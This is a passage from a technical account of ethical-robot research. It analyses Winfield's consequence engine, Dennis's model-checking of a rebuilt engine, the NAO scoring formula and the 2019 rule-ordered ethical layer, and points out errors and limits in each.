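The engine took no longer to make an equal choice than an easy one, and the robot lost time by driving back and forth. Some reporters, however, treated the failures as a kind of moral agony. Giant Freakin Robot's *Asimov's First Law In Action* said that the robot "pondered the decision for so long" that both proxy humans died, and asked what use an ambivalent robot would be. It also said that there was no clever way to save both, although the robot had done so in three runs. It did add that the robot "wasn't really thinking anything".

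Elektor was closer to the data, describing a robot that went back and forth between the two and sometimes saved one or both. Create Digital, an Australian engineering magazine, quoted Winfield's explanation that the robot recalculates everything from scratch every half-second, so it can change its decision each time. Sharkey also attributes the apparent hesitation to the programming, which required the robot to intercept both proxy humans but gave it no way to prioritise.

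Winfield had encouraged the more colourful versions. He wrote on his blog that the robot "changes its mind", and a caption in the paper says that it "cannot decide" whom to rescue. When a reader of the blog objected that the robot had no mind to make up, he agreed that his wording was too anthropomorphic but maintained that the robot does change its decision.

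## The 2015 proof: model checking a rebuilt consequence engine

The trials tested the robot from a few starting layouts, but a proof could cover every case. In September 2014, the month Winfield's team presented the trials, Louise Dennis began fitting the consequence engine into Liverpool's model-checking tools. Dennis and colleagues presented the result at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, in January 2015.

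Dennis built a new engine in Java for the model checking instead of using the program that had driven the robot. Winfield's team had written that program in Python, and AJPF, the Liverpool model checker, works only on programs that run as Java. Dennis also replaced the arena with a much simpler world. The log of her work, Verifiable Autonomy's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), starts on 24 September, and the prototype took less than a week.

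### Two rules and a filter

The new engine is a program in a small declarative language, one in which the programmer specifies what counts as the right answer and gives few instructions about the order of the steps. The programmer supplies a severity for each kind of outcome and an order of priority among types of actor, such as humans before robots. Two rules do the rest:

1. *Model applicable actions.* The engine simulates every action open to the robot and attaches the predicted outcomes to it. Each outcome names who suffers it, for example (human, hole).
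2. *Evaluate outcomes.* The engine filters the actions for the type of actor with the highest priority, then filters what is left for the next type, and so on down the list.

To define the filter, let S(h, a) be the total severity of everything the simulation predicts for actors of type h if the robot takes action a. From a set of actions A, the filter keeps

keep(h, A) = { a ∈ A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, b) for every b ∈ A }

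It keeps the actions with the lowest total for that type of actor, including ties. With humans first, the engine outputs keep(robot, keep(human, A)). The ordinary controller then picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

The 2014 thought experiment, which assigns a severity of 4 to a collision and 10 to a fall, illustrates how the filter works. The last column changes one detail, so that the robot bumps into the person but fails to stop her.

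| Candidate action | Robot's total | Human's total | Human's total if the collision does not stop her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the original scenario, filtering for the human leaves only "ahead right". There is then no alternative to compare it with when filtering for the robot, so the robot accepts the collision, as it did under the 2014 rule.

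If the collision would not stop her, "ahead right" leads to both a collision and a fall for her, which add up to 14. The controller first filters for the human, removing "ahead right" and keeping the three actions that score 10. It then filters for the robot, removing "ahead" because that would take the robot into the hole too. This leaves a choice between turning left and standing still.

The filter also makes the 2014 rule consistent with Asimov's third law. It keeps the action that the robot survives when two actions block the person equally well.

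When several people are in danger, the engine treats them as one type and adds up their outcomes. Dennis's first version scored an action by its worst single outcome, so if one person was beyond help, every action scored 10 and the engine did not favour saving anyone else. She changed this on 1 October, noting in the log that a robot able to save only one of two humans would now at least save that one.

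### A robot and two humans on a grid

Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid. The hole was in the centre, the robot and two humans started in a column along one edge, and the goal lay beyond the hole. At each tick of the clock, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could travel any distance in one tick, but only in a straight line, and it fell into the hole if its path crossed it. It therefore needed at least two moves to reach its goal.

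AJPF explored every run of the engine, the robot and the grid together. It proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not prove that humans never fell, because a human fell in some runs.

Those falls happened because the robot always moved first to a corner on the far side, the safe square closest to its goal. It could not detect that a human was in danger until that human had taken a step and was next to the hole. By then the robot was in its corner, and when human 2 was in danger, the hole could lie directly between them, so the robot would have fallen in before reaching human 2.

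Dennis and colleagues then tried a weaker property. They had the simulated surroundings supply two more facts to the robot: whether each human was in danger, and whether there was a safe path to that human. The robot's program made no use of these facts, which were there only so that a property could refer to them. For human 1, the property they report proving is

□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole))

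and they report proving its counterpart for human 2. The intended meaning is that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, that human never falls.

As printed, however, the formula is much weaker, because the opening □ ("always") covers only the part before the arrow. The condition is then that the robot believes *at every moment of the run* that human 1 is in danger and reachable. No run meets that condition, because nobody is in danger at the start. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so the printed formula would hold even for a robot that ignored the humans.

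This is probably a misplaced bracket. The accompanying text begins "it is always the case that if", which suggests that the □ should cover the whole implication:

□((B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole)))

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) instead states the result as follows: a human does not fall if the robot can find a safe route to them every time it thinks they are in danger. This is slightly weaker than the corrected formula because it does not cover runs where the robot has a path at first and loses it later. The published formula does not show which version AJPF tested. Either version would be a real result about the grid, but would not imply that the robot will usually have a path.

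### How often human 2 falls

AJPF gives only yes-or-no results, so Dennis exported the model to PRISM, a second checker that combines exhaustive search with numerical calculation to find the probability of an event. According to the 2015 paper, human 1 never falls and human 2 falls with probability 0.71875.

The figure for human 2 appears to be the wrong way round. The log preserves PRISM's output, and there 0.71875 is the answer to a query about the probability that human 2 *never* falls. The probability of a fall would then be 1 − 0.71875 = 0.28125. The log also has results from before and after Dennis changed how the engine combines outcomes:

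| Event | Worst outcome only (30 September) | Summed outcomes (6 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Human 1 falls | 0.125 | 0 |
| Human 2 falls | 0.28125 | 0.28125 |
| Both fall | 0.0625 | 0 |

A hand calculation supports this reading. A human needs two steps to fall, and an undisturbed robot reaches its goal in two ticks. The run evidently ends then, because otherwise a human who steps forward half the time would eventually reach the hole, and the figure for human 1 could not be zero.

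In the September version, both humans step forward on the first tick with probability 1/4. The robot can then no longer help Human 2, so every action looks equally bad and it continues to its goal. Human 1 takes the fatal second step with probability 1/2, and both humans take it with probability 1/4. The resulting probabilities, 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 and 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625, match PRISM's two figures exactly.

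In a run of two ticks, human 2 likewise falls with probability 1/4 if nobody helps. A total of 0.28125 is only slightly higher, and the difference could arise because rescuing human 1 prolongs some runs. A total of 0.71875 is too high for such short runs. Even if every run lasted four ticks and human 2 never got help, the probability of a fall would be only 0.6875.

The October column also shows that changing the filter to add up the outcomes prevented every fall by human 1 and left human 2's risk unchanged. When the robot could not save one person, it no longer abandoned another it could save.

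A 28% risk for human 2 is compatible with the property that Dennis and colleagues proved for both humans, because the property covers only humans the robot can safely reach. Human 2 falls when the hole blocks the robot's way. The researchers had not expected the property to hold for both humans. If both had been in danger and within reach at once, the robot could have saved only one, and the property would have failed for the other. That never happened, because whenever both moved towards the hole together, the hole was between the robot and human 2.

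This result depended on how the robot happened to break ties between equally good squares. Dennis and colleagues point out that choosing among them at random would have changed the outcome. The robot would then sometimes have started from the other far corner, and human 1 would probably have lost its perfect record too.

### Why the figures differ from the physical experiment

The physical robot saved at least one proxy human in about 58% of runs, while on the grid at least one human always survives. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot can reach any square in one tick. They also note that the e-pucks acting as proxy humans drove steadily towards the hole, so small differences in timing and direction determined which was in danger first, whereas the humans on the grid make a random choice at every tick.

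The coin has a large effect on how safe the robot looks. In the arena, a proxy human that nobody intercepted would almost certainly have reached the hole, but on the grid an unaided human survives a two-tick run three times out of four. Human 2's 72% survival rate is therefore no better than it would have been with a robot that ignored everyone and drove to its goal. Human 1 did benefit, as the robot cut the risk from about 25% to zero.

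The robot on Dennis and colleagues' grid moves too fast to dither, which was the main failure in the physical trial. The e-puck ran out of time because each change of target undid some of its driving, but a robot that arrives within one tick can't change target partway. The rebuilt engine starts afresh at every tick, as the original did, so it might well dither on a grid where a rescue took several moves. A model checker would be good at finding this failure, since it would return a run in which the robot turned back and forth until both humans fell.

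Dennis's 2023 slides classify the grid study as "scenario probing", which means exploring whether the system chooses correctly in a specific setting. That description seems right, because AJPF covered every run, but only in one small world with one starting position.

### Checking the engine on its own

Dennis and colleagues also wanted a result that did not depend on the grid. They extended the language so that the engine stored its predictions and selected actions as beliefs, which can be used in the properties AJPF checks. They then replaced the grid with a verification environment that gives the engine every combination of inputs.

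This environment contained only four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, with no squares, humans or robots. When the engine queried the consequences of an action, the environment returned any subset of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human has a collision, and the robot has a collision. Each action could have any of 2⁴ = 16 sets of outcomes, giving 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations across the four actions.

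AJPF explored them all and proved that if the engine selects a₁ and predicts that the human will end up in the hole, it predicts the same for a₂, a₃ and a₄. It also proved that if the engine selects a₁ and predicts that the robot will fall, then each of the other actions would put the human in the hole, put the robot in the hole, or involve the human in a collision.

With severities of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, the result about human falls can be proved by hand. If a₁ includes the human's fall, its total for humans is at least 10. The filter keeps a₁ only if no other action has a lower total, so every other action must also score at least 10. A collision alone adds only 4, so each of them must include the fall. This argument works for any number of actions. AJPF verified that the program implementing the filter behaves this way, which a proof about the filter's definition cannot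 do.

The argument also assumes that a fall outweighs everything else that can happen to humans under one action. The environment guaranteed this by returning at most one human fall and one human collision, but it is not guaranteed in real crowds. Suppose that standing still would let one person fall, while pushing through a group to save her would mean colliding with three people. The severities add up to 10 for standing still and 12 for pushing through, so the engine would stand still and let her fall, even though an action without a fall was available. Whether this is a defect depends on how bad the collisions are, but the proved priority of falls over collisions does not carry over to groups.

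The method was also slow. According to Verifiable Autonomy, checking the first property took almost two hours. Dennis and Fisher had already described AJPF as "relatively slow" when they introduced it. Each further action multiplies the number of combinations by 16, so at the same rate, adding a fifth action would take the check to more than a day. The robot in the arena had 30 candidate actions, which would give about 10³⁶ combinations.

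In practice, nobody would need to check all of those. The filter treats every action alike, so a mistake in comparing 30 actions would probably also show up when comparing four. This is a reason to trust the larger engine, but AJPF did not prove that engine correct.

### What the language leaves out

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language is simple. The engine simulates one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave it with only bad options later. In the grid example, moving to the far corner hurt nobody but left the robot unable to reach human 2. Looking two moves ahead might have kept the robot on the near side until the humans were safe, but it would have required many more simulations.

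The priorities are also rigid. The engine filters actions by their outcomes for humans before it considers the robot, so even a slight difference for a human outweighs any difference for the robot. Dennis and colleagues mention a robot that could move "too close" to someone to avoid being destroyed. Many people would want it to move, but the researchers' language cannot express that exception.

The engine also cannot take account of context, because an outcome has the same severity whatever the circumstances. This matters most for robots in the home, where a duty to report something may conflict with a person's privacy. The right choice then depends on what has happened and who would be told. The programmer has to set the priorities in advance because the engine cannot work them out.

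The last limitation is that the engine relies on its simulator. In the isolated check, AJPF chose the environment's predictions and the engine only ranked them, so the proof concerns the *predicted* fall. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an action will keep someone safe, the engine can select that action, let the person fall and still satisfy every property that Dennis and colleagues proved.

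### Which program the proof covers

A model-checking result has the form M ⊨ φ, which means that the property φ holds in every run of the model M. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses this notation in its account of the Liverpool tools. In the grid study, M was the new Java engine together with a simple robot and the 5 by 5 world. In the isolated check, M was the same engine, extended with beliefs and connected to the environment of abstract actions. It was never the program that drove the e-puck, and the two programs differ in more than language:

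| | The robot's program (2014) | The rebuilt engine on the grid (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | a small declarative language that runs in Java |
| Predictions | 10 seconds of simulated driving | the squares that a straight line crosses |
| Options | 30 target points | squares on the grid |
| Choice | highest weighted sum of several scores | lowest severity for humans, then for robots, then distance to the goal |
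| Movement | about 5 cm between choices | any distance between choices |

The most important difference between the original engine and the rebuilt one is how they choose actions. Dennis and Fisher explain that the verification involved converting the robot's numerical scoring into logical reasoning about outcomes. The original added a score for being near the goal to a score for being near a person in danger, so in principle a large enough gain in one could outweigh a loss in the other. In the rebuilt engine, no gain for the robot can outweigh harm to a human. Dennis and colleagues say that suitable weights can make the sum behave like this strict ordering, and that Winfield's team had chosen such weights. They may well be right, but they did not prove this claim about the Python program.

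Rewriting the engine in Java added a level of modelling that checking a program directly is meant to avoid. The Java proofs would not have revealed a mistake in the Python code, a badly chosen weight or a fault in the tracking system.

Short summaries tend to omit this distinction. The paper's abstract refers to verifying "our consequence engine", and Dennis and Fisher later wrote that the e-puck system "was also verified", although they also described the conversion. The paper's conclusion is more exact, claiming only an executable model of the engine. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) also describes the work as a check of a reimplemented case study. When the workshop accepted the paper in November 2014, Dennis and colleagues called the work "only preliminary" and the setting of the isolated proof "very abstract".

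Using the verified engine to drive a robot would have made the gap much narrower. Dennis and colleagues planned to do this, since their tools could already connect to the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software. But the next Bristol robots did not use the engine, though the MCAPL Project, which maintains the tools, still distributes it as a "Declarative Ethical Governor". In 2019, the two groups tried for the first time to check rules that a robot itself had followed.

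## The humanoid experiments: choosing by a single score

The next Bristol robots were NAOs, humanoids about 60 cm tall that can walk, talk and gesture. Winfield (2015) explains in *Towards ethical robots* that the e-pucks were poorly suited to the research, which is really about how people and robots interact. NAOs have almost nothing in common with e-pucks, so Dieter Vanderelst, the project's postdoctoral researcher, rebuilt the consequence engine from scratch.

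The new engine was part of an ethical layer that supervised an ordinary controller. The layer simulated each candidate action, gave the predicted outcome a single score and steered the robot towards the highest-scoring action. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes the layer and four experiments meant to show that the robot followed all three of Asimov's laws in the right order of priority.

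### Thinking as simulation

According to the simulation theory of cognition, thinking uses the same brain processes as perceiving and acting. Someone who imagines crossing a room runs through the movements without making them. Each imagined movement calls up the sensations it would normally cause, and these prompt the next one. On this view, a person predicts the consequences of an action by mentally rehearsing it.

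Vanderelst and Winfield contrast this with the logical rule-checking of earlier designs such as Arkin's governor. They argue that human thinking is very different from manipulating abstract symbols by rule, and that other areas of robotics had already used simulation to get around the limits of logical reasoning. A preprint of the paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), gives a more practical reason. A stored table of actions and their usual outcomes takes less computation to use than a simulator, but a simulator can also make correct predictions in situations that nobody has entered in the table.

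The practical reason is the stronger one, because the experiments do not test the theory of cognition and the design draws little on it. Vanderelst and Winfield say that cognitive science has not worked out how the brain computes its simulations, so they based theirs on what the robot needed. The robot also still needed logic, since the rule that ranked the predicted outcomes was a conditional formula. They end up offering simulation as an addition to logical methods rather than a replacement, which seems right.

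They also took from psychology the idea that a few options are enough. One model of how people switch strategies fitted the data best when it assumed that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time. The NAO considered at most five actions, compared with the e-puck's thirty. Simulating fewer actions makes a robot quicker to respond, though limits on human memory are a weak argument for limiting one.

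The simulation theory of cognition differs from the simulation theory of mind, which says that people understand others by simulating them. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) proposes the same kind of internal model as a computer version of the simulation theory of mind.

### One cycle of the layer

Two small tables marked locations A and B in a 3 m by 2.5 m arena. Before each trial, the team designated one location as dangerous. A motion-capture system tracked the robots and the tables, as in the e-puck trials. The proxy human walked at up to 3 cm per second and the ethical robot at up to 8 cm per second, a larger speed advantage than the e-puck had. The layer ran about once a second.

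Suppose the proxy human is walking towards A. The robot first measures the angle between the proxy human's gaze and the direction of each table, and takes the table with the smaller angle as the proxy human's goal. It assumes the proxy human will walk there in a straight line.

The controller then lists places the robot could go. These are the two tables and three points evenly spaced along the proxy human's expected path. The controller drops any place that the proxy human would reach before the robot. If the proxy human is standing still, only the two tables remain.

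For each place on the list, the layer simulates both robots moving in straight lines. If they come within 0.5 m of each other, both stop there in the simulation, because the real robots had a collision routine that did the same. Otherwise each reaches its destination. The final positions determine the score.

This simulation is much cruder than the e-puck's, but it has no 10-second limit. It follows each path to its end, so the robot could detect the danger almost as soon as the proxy human set off, even though a 2 m walk takes the proxy human over a minute.

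That early warning depends on guessing the goal correctly. The experiment made this easy because there were only two possible goals and the proxy human was programmed to turn its head towards the right one. People's gaze is a less reliable guide because they do not always look where they are going. A follow-up experiment in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) used the direction of movement to infer the goal instead.

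In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, University of Bergen master's students Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the layer for a simulated world of 15 by 15 squares, some filled with lava. They made the guess harder by giving the robot only the direction the person was facing and how close the lava was. In one variation, the person's route passed near the lava without crossing it, but the robot still tried to block the person.

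### From three considerations to one number

The layer first scores safety. If an agent ends up *d* metres from the dangerous location, its safety is

s(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The 0.25 sets the distance at which safety is one half, and the 10 sets how steeply the curve rises there. An agent scores 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.50 at 25 cm away, 0.92 at 50 cm and more than 0.99 at a metre. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the two constants arbitrarily and say that other values give similar results.

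The layer calculates this for the human and for the robot. It also records obedience, *o*, as 1 if the action carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one and 0 if there is no order. The desirability of the action is then

D = s(robot) + 0.75 × *o*, if s(human) is above 0.75

D = s(human), if s(human) is 0.75 or less

The threshold of 0.75 corresponds to about 36 cm from the danger. Beyond that distance, the person counts as safe, and only obedience and the robot's own safety affect the score. Closer than that, only the person's safety affects it.

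The sign before the second 0.75 is garbled in text copies of the paper and could be either a multiplication sign or a minus. It must be a multiplication sign for the formula to produce the behaviour reported in the fourth experiment.

### The four experiments

In every experiment the robot began with B as its goal. The team used the same program throughout and changed only the goals, the orders and which table was dangerous. The proxy human gave its orders aloud, and the ethical robot used speech recognition to understand them.

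The scores in this table follow from the formula, assuming that the tables are at least 1 m apart and that the robot is 1 m from A when it blocks the proxy human.

| Experiment | Dangerous table | Proxy human | What the robot did | What it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | B | stands still | went to A (1.00) | going to B (0.08) |
| 2. Obedience | B | stands still, having ordered the robot to B | went to B (0.83) | going to A (0.25) |
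| 3. Human safety | A | walks to A | blocked the proxy human, then went to B (1.00) | going straight to B (0.08) |
| 4. Human safety against an order | A | walks to A, having ordered the robot to B | blocked the proxy human, then went to B (0.25) | going straight to B (0.08) |

Each experiment isolates one priority. The robot avoided B in experiment 1, so the order must have made it go there in experiment 2. In experiment 3 it approached a danger to protect someone else and ended up closer to the danger than the proxy human did. In experiment 4 it postponed an order so that it could make a rescue, then carried the order out. The preprint adds a control in which the robot received the same order but B was the dangerous table. The proxy human was then safe at A, and the robot went straight to B, so it had not simply learned to ignore orders whenever the proxy human was moving.

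The rescues worked because the proxy human halted when the robot came within half a metre, and stayed put when the robot left. A person would probably have continued to A.

The robot was also in less danger in the arena than in the simulation. The layer predicted that a robot sent to B would end up at B itself, with a safety of 0.08, but the collision routine stopped the robots half a metre from their goal, where the formula gives 0.92. Experiment 2 still tests the robot's choice, because that choice depended on the prediction. However, the robot did not enter the region that the formula treats as unsafe when it obeyed.

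Vanderelst and Winfield plot five trials of the first experiment and present the other experiments in the same format, so there were probably about twenty trials in all. They describe the robot as behaving correctly in each experiment. Five successes in five trials are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 45%. All the trials used the same layout, the same proxy human and the same speed advantage.

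A few runs show more about which priorities the program applies than about how reliable it is. If the robot goes to B in five runs with the order and avoids B in five runs without it, chance is an unlikely explanation. But these runs establish the priorities only for the outcomes the robot compared. The formula has to be checked separately for other outcomes, which takes only arithmetic.

### Whether human safety always comes first

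Asimov's laws require the robot to rescue a person even if it has to disobey an order. The table shows experiment 4 again, with different values for how close the robot must come to A to block the proxy human, who stops half a metre short of the robot. The last column shows what would happen if the formula subtracted 0.75 instead of multiplying by it.

| Action | Human's distance from A | D with multiplication | D with subtraction |
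|---|---|---|---|
| Obey and go to B | 0 m | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Block from 1 m | 1.5 m | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Block from 0.5 m | 1 m | 0.17 | −0.83 |
| Block from 0.3 m | 0.8 m | −0.13 | −1.13 |

With subtraction, obeying always scores highest and the proxy human walks into danger, which contradicts the reported result. With multiplication, the first two blocking actions score higher than obeying, but the third does not. Obeying scores higher when the robot has to come within about 41 cm of the danger, so a robot that could make the rescue only from 30 cm away would follow its order to go to B and let the person come to harm.

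The formula therefore does not always rank human safety above obedience. It penalises a disobedient rescue for both the disobedience and the danger to the robot, and together these penalties can outweigh the person's life. A robot following Asimov's laws would ignore both.

The formula also goes wrong at the threshold. Suppose the robot has been given an order and can intervene in two ways, both of which disobey it. One leaves the person 30 cm from the danger and scores 0.62, because at that distance only her safety counts. The other leaves her completely safe, but the penalty for disobedience then applies and the score cannot exceed 0.25, so the robot would choose the first and leave her in danger.

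The constants also matter more than Vanderelst and Winfield suggest. If the slope were 4 instead of 10, a person standing at the dangerous spot would score 0.27. A rescue that disobeyed the order and left her beyond the threshold could score at most 0.25, so in experiment 4 the robot would prefer obeying its order to any such rescue.

These faults are easy to repair. Adding 2 to the score of every action that leaves the person safe would put the lowest of them at 1.33, above the 0.75 that any other action can reach. The preprint's formula already ranked the actions correctly. It used the person's safety alone whenever she was in danger or had given an order, and otherwise added her safety to the robot's. All actions that left her safe, and only those, scored above 0.75. The layer had no score for obedience, but if every option was equally safe for her, it did not interfere and the robot carried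 out its order.

The preprint and the journal paper describe the same four experiments, so it is not entirely clear which formula controlled the robots. Vanderelst and Winfield released their code and data with the journal version, which should make it possible to check.

In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, the computer scientist Vivek Nallur (2020) calls the robot's ethics "extremely fragile" because a small change to the code, even a typing error, could reverse its priorities. Switching between multiplication and subtraction is such a change, and it reverses the result of experiment 4. Nallur concludes that only expensive and careful experiments can check such a robot. That is too pessimistic for a formula this short, since a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find a fault that the experiments did not reveal.

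### The margin of 0.2

Scores fluctuate from one measurement to the next, so in the journal paper the layer imposes the best action only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Otherwise the robot keeps its current goal.

This reduces needless switching. If the robot is heading for a position that scores 0.85 and another rises to 0.90, the lead is only 0.05 and the robot carries on. But the rule compares only the two best actions and ignores how bad the current one is. Suppose two rescues score 0.90 each while the robot's present course scores 0.08. Neither rescue leads the other, so the robot attempts neither and stays on its present course.

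Experiment 4 would have failed for a similar reason. A rescue that leaves the person clear of danger scores at most 0.25, and obeying scores 0.08. The difference is at most 0.17, so the robot would have continued to B.

In the preprint and the 2018 paper, the layer instead acts if the gap between the *highest* and *lowest* scores is more than 0.2. Going to A in experiment 4 would score −0.67, so the gap is 0.92 and the layer imposes the rescue. This version fits the reported behaviour, and the robots probably used it. However, it doesn't stop the robot from switching between two good rescues. The gap between a rescue and the worst option is large in every cycle, so the layer imposes whichever rescue scores slightly higher at the time.

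A margin that compares the best action with the robot's *current* one, like the one that would have steadied the e-puck, would avoid both problems. A rescue scoring 0.90 easily beats a current course scoring 0.08, so the robot would set off. It would then switch to the other rescue only if that scored at least 1.10. The robot would still need a coin toss or a fixed order to settle an exact tie at the start.

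### A second person walking faster

The preprint includes a test that the journal version leaves out. Vanderelst and Winfield made both tables dangerous and sent one proxy human to each, one walking faster than the other. They expected a sensible robot to stop the proxy closer to danger first and then try to stop the other. The layer added the two proxies' safety scores together. Their robot went for the slower proxy every time they varied the speeds.

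The robot chooses the slow walker because the formula rewards distance from danger, and a slow walker is still far from the table when the robot arrives. Suppose the robot could stop the slow person 1 m from danger or the fast person 40 cm from it. The person it leaves adds 0.08 in either case, so the totals are 1.08 for stopping the slow person and 0.89 for stopping the fast one.

By doing so, it may give up a chance to save both people. If each starts 2 m from a table, the one walking at 8 cm per second arrives after 25 seconds and the one walking at 3 cm per second after 67. A robot that stopped the fast walker after 15 seconds would have 52 seconds left to reach the slow one. The layer cannot take this into account because, like the 2015 engine, it looks only one action ahead.

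The team also ran ten trials with both proxy humans set to the same speed. Their actual speeds still varied a little, and the robot tried to save whichever was slower. The preprint does not give the number of successful rescues. The Bergen students avoided this preference by ranking people according to their distance from the lava. If two people were in equal danger, their robot chose the last one on its list.

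Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen that their robot would favour the slower person, and they took this as a reason to verify such software formally. Numerical scores make formal verification difficult, and in 2019 Bremner and colleagues replaced the single score with explicit rules.

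## The 2019 robot: explicit rules and plans of its own

Bremner and colleagues kept the NAO robots, the arena and the ethical layer, but changed the layer so that it generates its own interceptions when needed. It also compares predicted outcomes one consideration at a time, in a fixed order, instead of combining the considerations into a score.

### Three requirements

The design follows from three requirements. Ethical reasoning should be proactive, so that the robot can start something new when doing nothing would break an ethical rule. It should be transparent, so that people can inspect the reasoning and perhaps get the kind of explanation a person would give. It should also be verifiable, so that someone can prove it respects the values its designers chose.

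The last requirement comes from safety engineering, which normally requires high standards of validation for any system whose failure could injure someone. Bremner and colleagues extend these standards to what they call ethically-critical systems, which could damage any value that their community considers important. Such values would include privacy, dignity and free will, although the 2019 robot deals only with physical danger and obedience.

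Dennis and Fisher's longer list from 2018 also required ethical reasoning to handle several objectives, draw on different kinds of evidence and, in many cases, work in real time. Earlier robots did not meet even the shorter list. GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Anderson, used machine learning to derive an ethical principle from ethicists' judgements, and it could explain its decisions. But it had no simulator, so it could only react. The NAO that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed could anticipate harm, but its single score was hard to explain and verify.

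### One decision, step by step

Most robot controllers have roughly three levels. The top level sets a goal, such as fetching a beer from the fridge. The middle level breaks the goal into tasks, such as going to the fridge and opening the door, and the bottom level turns each task into movements. Bremner and colleagues put the ethical layer between tasks and movements because that position suited Asimov's laws best. Dennis contrasts layers of this kind, designed on the assumption that only some of a robot's reasoning involves ethics, with "global" systems that treat every decision as ethical.

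Suppose the robot is heading to object B while a person walks towards object A, which is dangerous. The task level proposes two actions, going to A and going to B, and the simulation module predicts the outcome of each. It infers the person's destination by extending a line in her direction of travel and taking the object closest to that line. It then simulates her and the robot moving along direct paths, and stops both if they come within half a metre of each other.

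The module also assumes that the person does not know which objects are dangerous, so the layer would try to block an engineer on her way to switch off a faulty machine.

Each simulation produces five measurements: how far from danger the person ends up, how far from danger the robot ends up, how far the robot is from its objective, how far it has walked, and how long it would wait at an interception point before the person arrived. The decision module receives all five separately.

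It first checks the person's distance from danger. Here she reaches A if the robot goes to B, and she still gets too close to danger if the robot goes to A. The decision module therefore calls the planner, which sends three interception points to the simulation module. The decision module then compares the results for all five actions and passes the best action to the movement level. A recorder, the ethical black box, logs the whole process. The layer repeats this cycle about once a second, which the team found by trial was fast enough without overloading the robot.

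### When the robot makes its own plans

In the 2017 design, the ordinary controller added interception points whenever the human was moving, whether or not she was in danger. The new planner adds them only when every action the controller proposes would leave her too close to danger. When nobody is at risk, the layer simulates two actions instead of five. The controller also no longer needs any information about rescues.

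The new planner also chooses its points slightly differently. It starts with the earliest point the robot can reach in time and adds two more, equally spaced, further along. This keeps all three points usable, whereas the 2017 controller sometimes lost some because the robot could not reach them in time.

A weakness of the trigger is that it depends only on the person's safety. Suppose the robot is going to a dangerous place on an errand and would happen to block the person's path on the way. She would be safe, so the planner would not run, even if a different interception could have kept her equally safe without putting the robot in danger. That interception would be preferable under the third law, but the decision module can choose only among proposed actions, and this one would not have been proposed.

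### Comparing actions in a strict order

The decision module compares two actions by these considerations, in this order:

1. how far the person ends up from danger;
2. how close the robot gets to the place a human has ordered it to go to;
3. how far the robot ends up from danger;
4. how far the robot walks, if the person is already close to danger, or how long it waits for her, if she is not.

The first three considerations correspond to Asimov's laws. If the robot has no order to follow, the module skips the second. A later consideration matters only when all the earlier ones tie, so no amount of obedience or safety for the robot can make up for a worse outcome for the person.

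This repairs the fault in the 2017 formula that could make the robot obey an order instead of rescuing someone.

The team added the fourth consideration, which has two parts called laws 4a and 4b. Law 4a favors a longer wait, which makes an interception more likely to succeed if the simulator's estimate of someone's speed or path is wrong. Law 4b favors a shorter walk because the robot is then less likely to fall over on the way.

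The change has a cost, since the single score was quick to compute and engineers could tune it through its parameters.

### What a threshold changes

If the robot compared exact distances, the first comparison would almost always decide, because two simulations rarely leave the person in exactly the same place. The module therefore has a threshold for each distance, and two actions that are both good enough count as equal. For a distance from danger *d* and a threshold θ, action *s* is better than action *t* when

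*d*(*t*) < θ and *d*(*s*) > *d*(*t*)

This amounts to capping every distance at θ before comparing. For the distance to an ordered destination, where smaller is better, the inequalities are reversed. (The paper's formal definition has them the wrong way round, but its prose and the experiments agree with the version given here.)

A made-up example shows how much depends on θ. The person is far from A but walking towards it, and the robot has no orders. If the robot blocks her path, she stops half a metre short of it.

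| Candidate action | Person's distance from A | Robot's distance from A | Robot's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 0.5 m | 1.7 m | none |
| First interception point | 1.9 m | 1.4 m | 2 s |
| Second interception point | 1.6 m | 1.1 m | 12 s |
| Third interception point | 1.3 m | 0.8 m | 22 s |

Suppose the thresholds for the person and the robot are both 1.5 m. The module rules out going to B and the third point because they leave the person too close to A. The first two points tie on her safety. Both put the robot within 1.5 m of A, so the module compares them on the robot's safety and chooses the first, which keeps the robot 1.4 m from A rather than 1.1 m. It does not need to compare waiting times.

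With thresholds of 1 m, all three interceptions keep the person far enough away, but the third is eliminated because it puts the robot only 0.8 m from A. The first two now tie on both criteria, and the robot chooses the second because it would wait longer there. With thresholds of 0.75 m, all three tie on both criteria and the robot chooses the third. The rules are the same throughout, but the person ends up 1.9 m from the danger in the first case and 1.3 m in the last.

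Another threshold determines how close the robot must get to the place it was ordered to go for that to count as obeying. In one of the team's experiments, the human ordered the robot to go to A, which was dangerous. The threshold was 0.5 m and B was farther than that from A, so the robot went to A. If the threshold had been 3 m, going to B would also have counted as obeying, and the robot would have gone there to protect itself.

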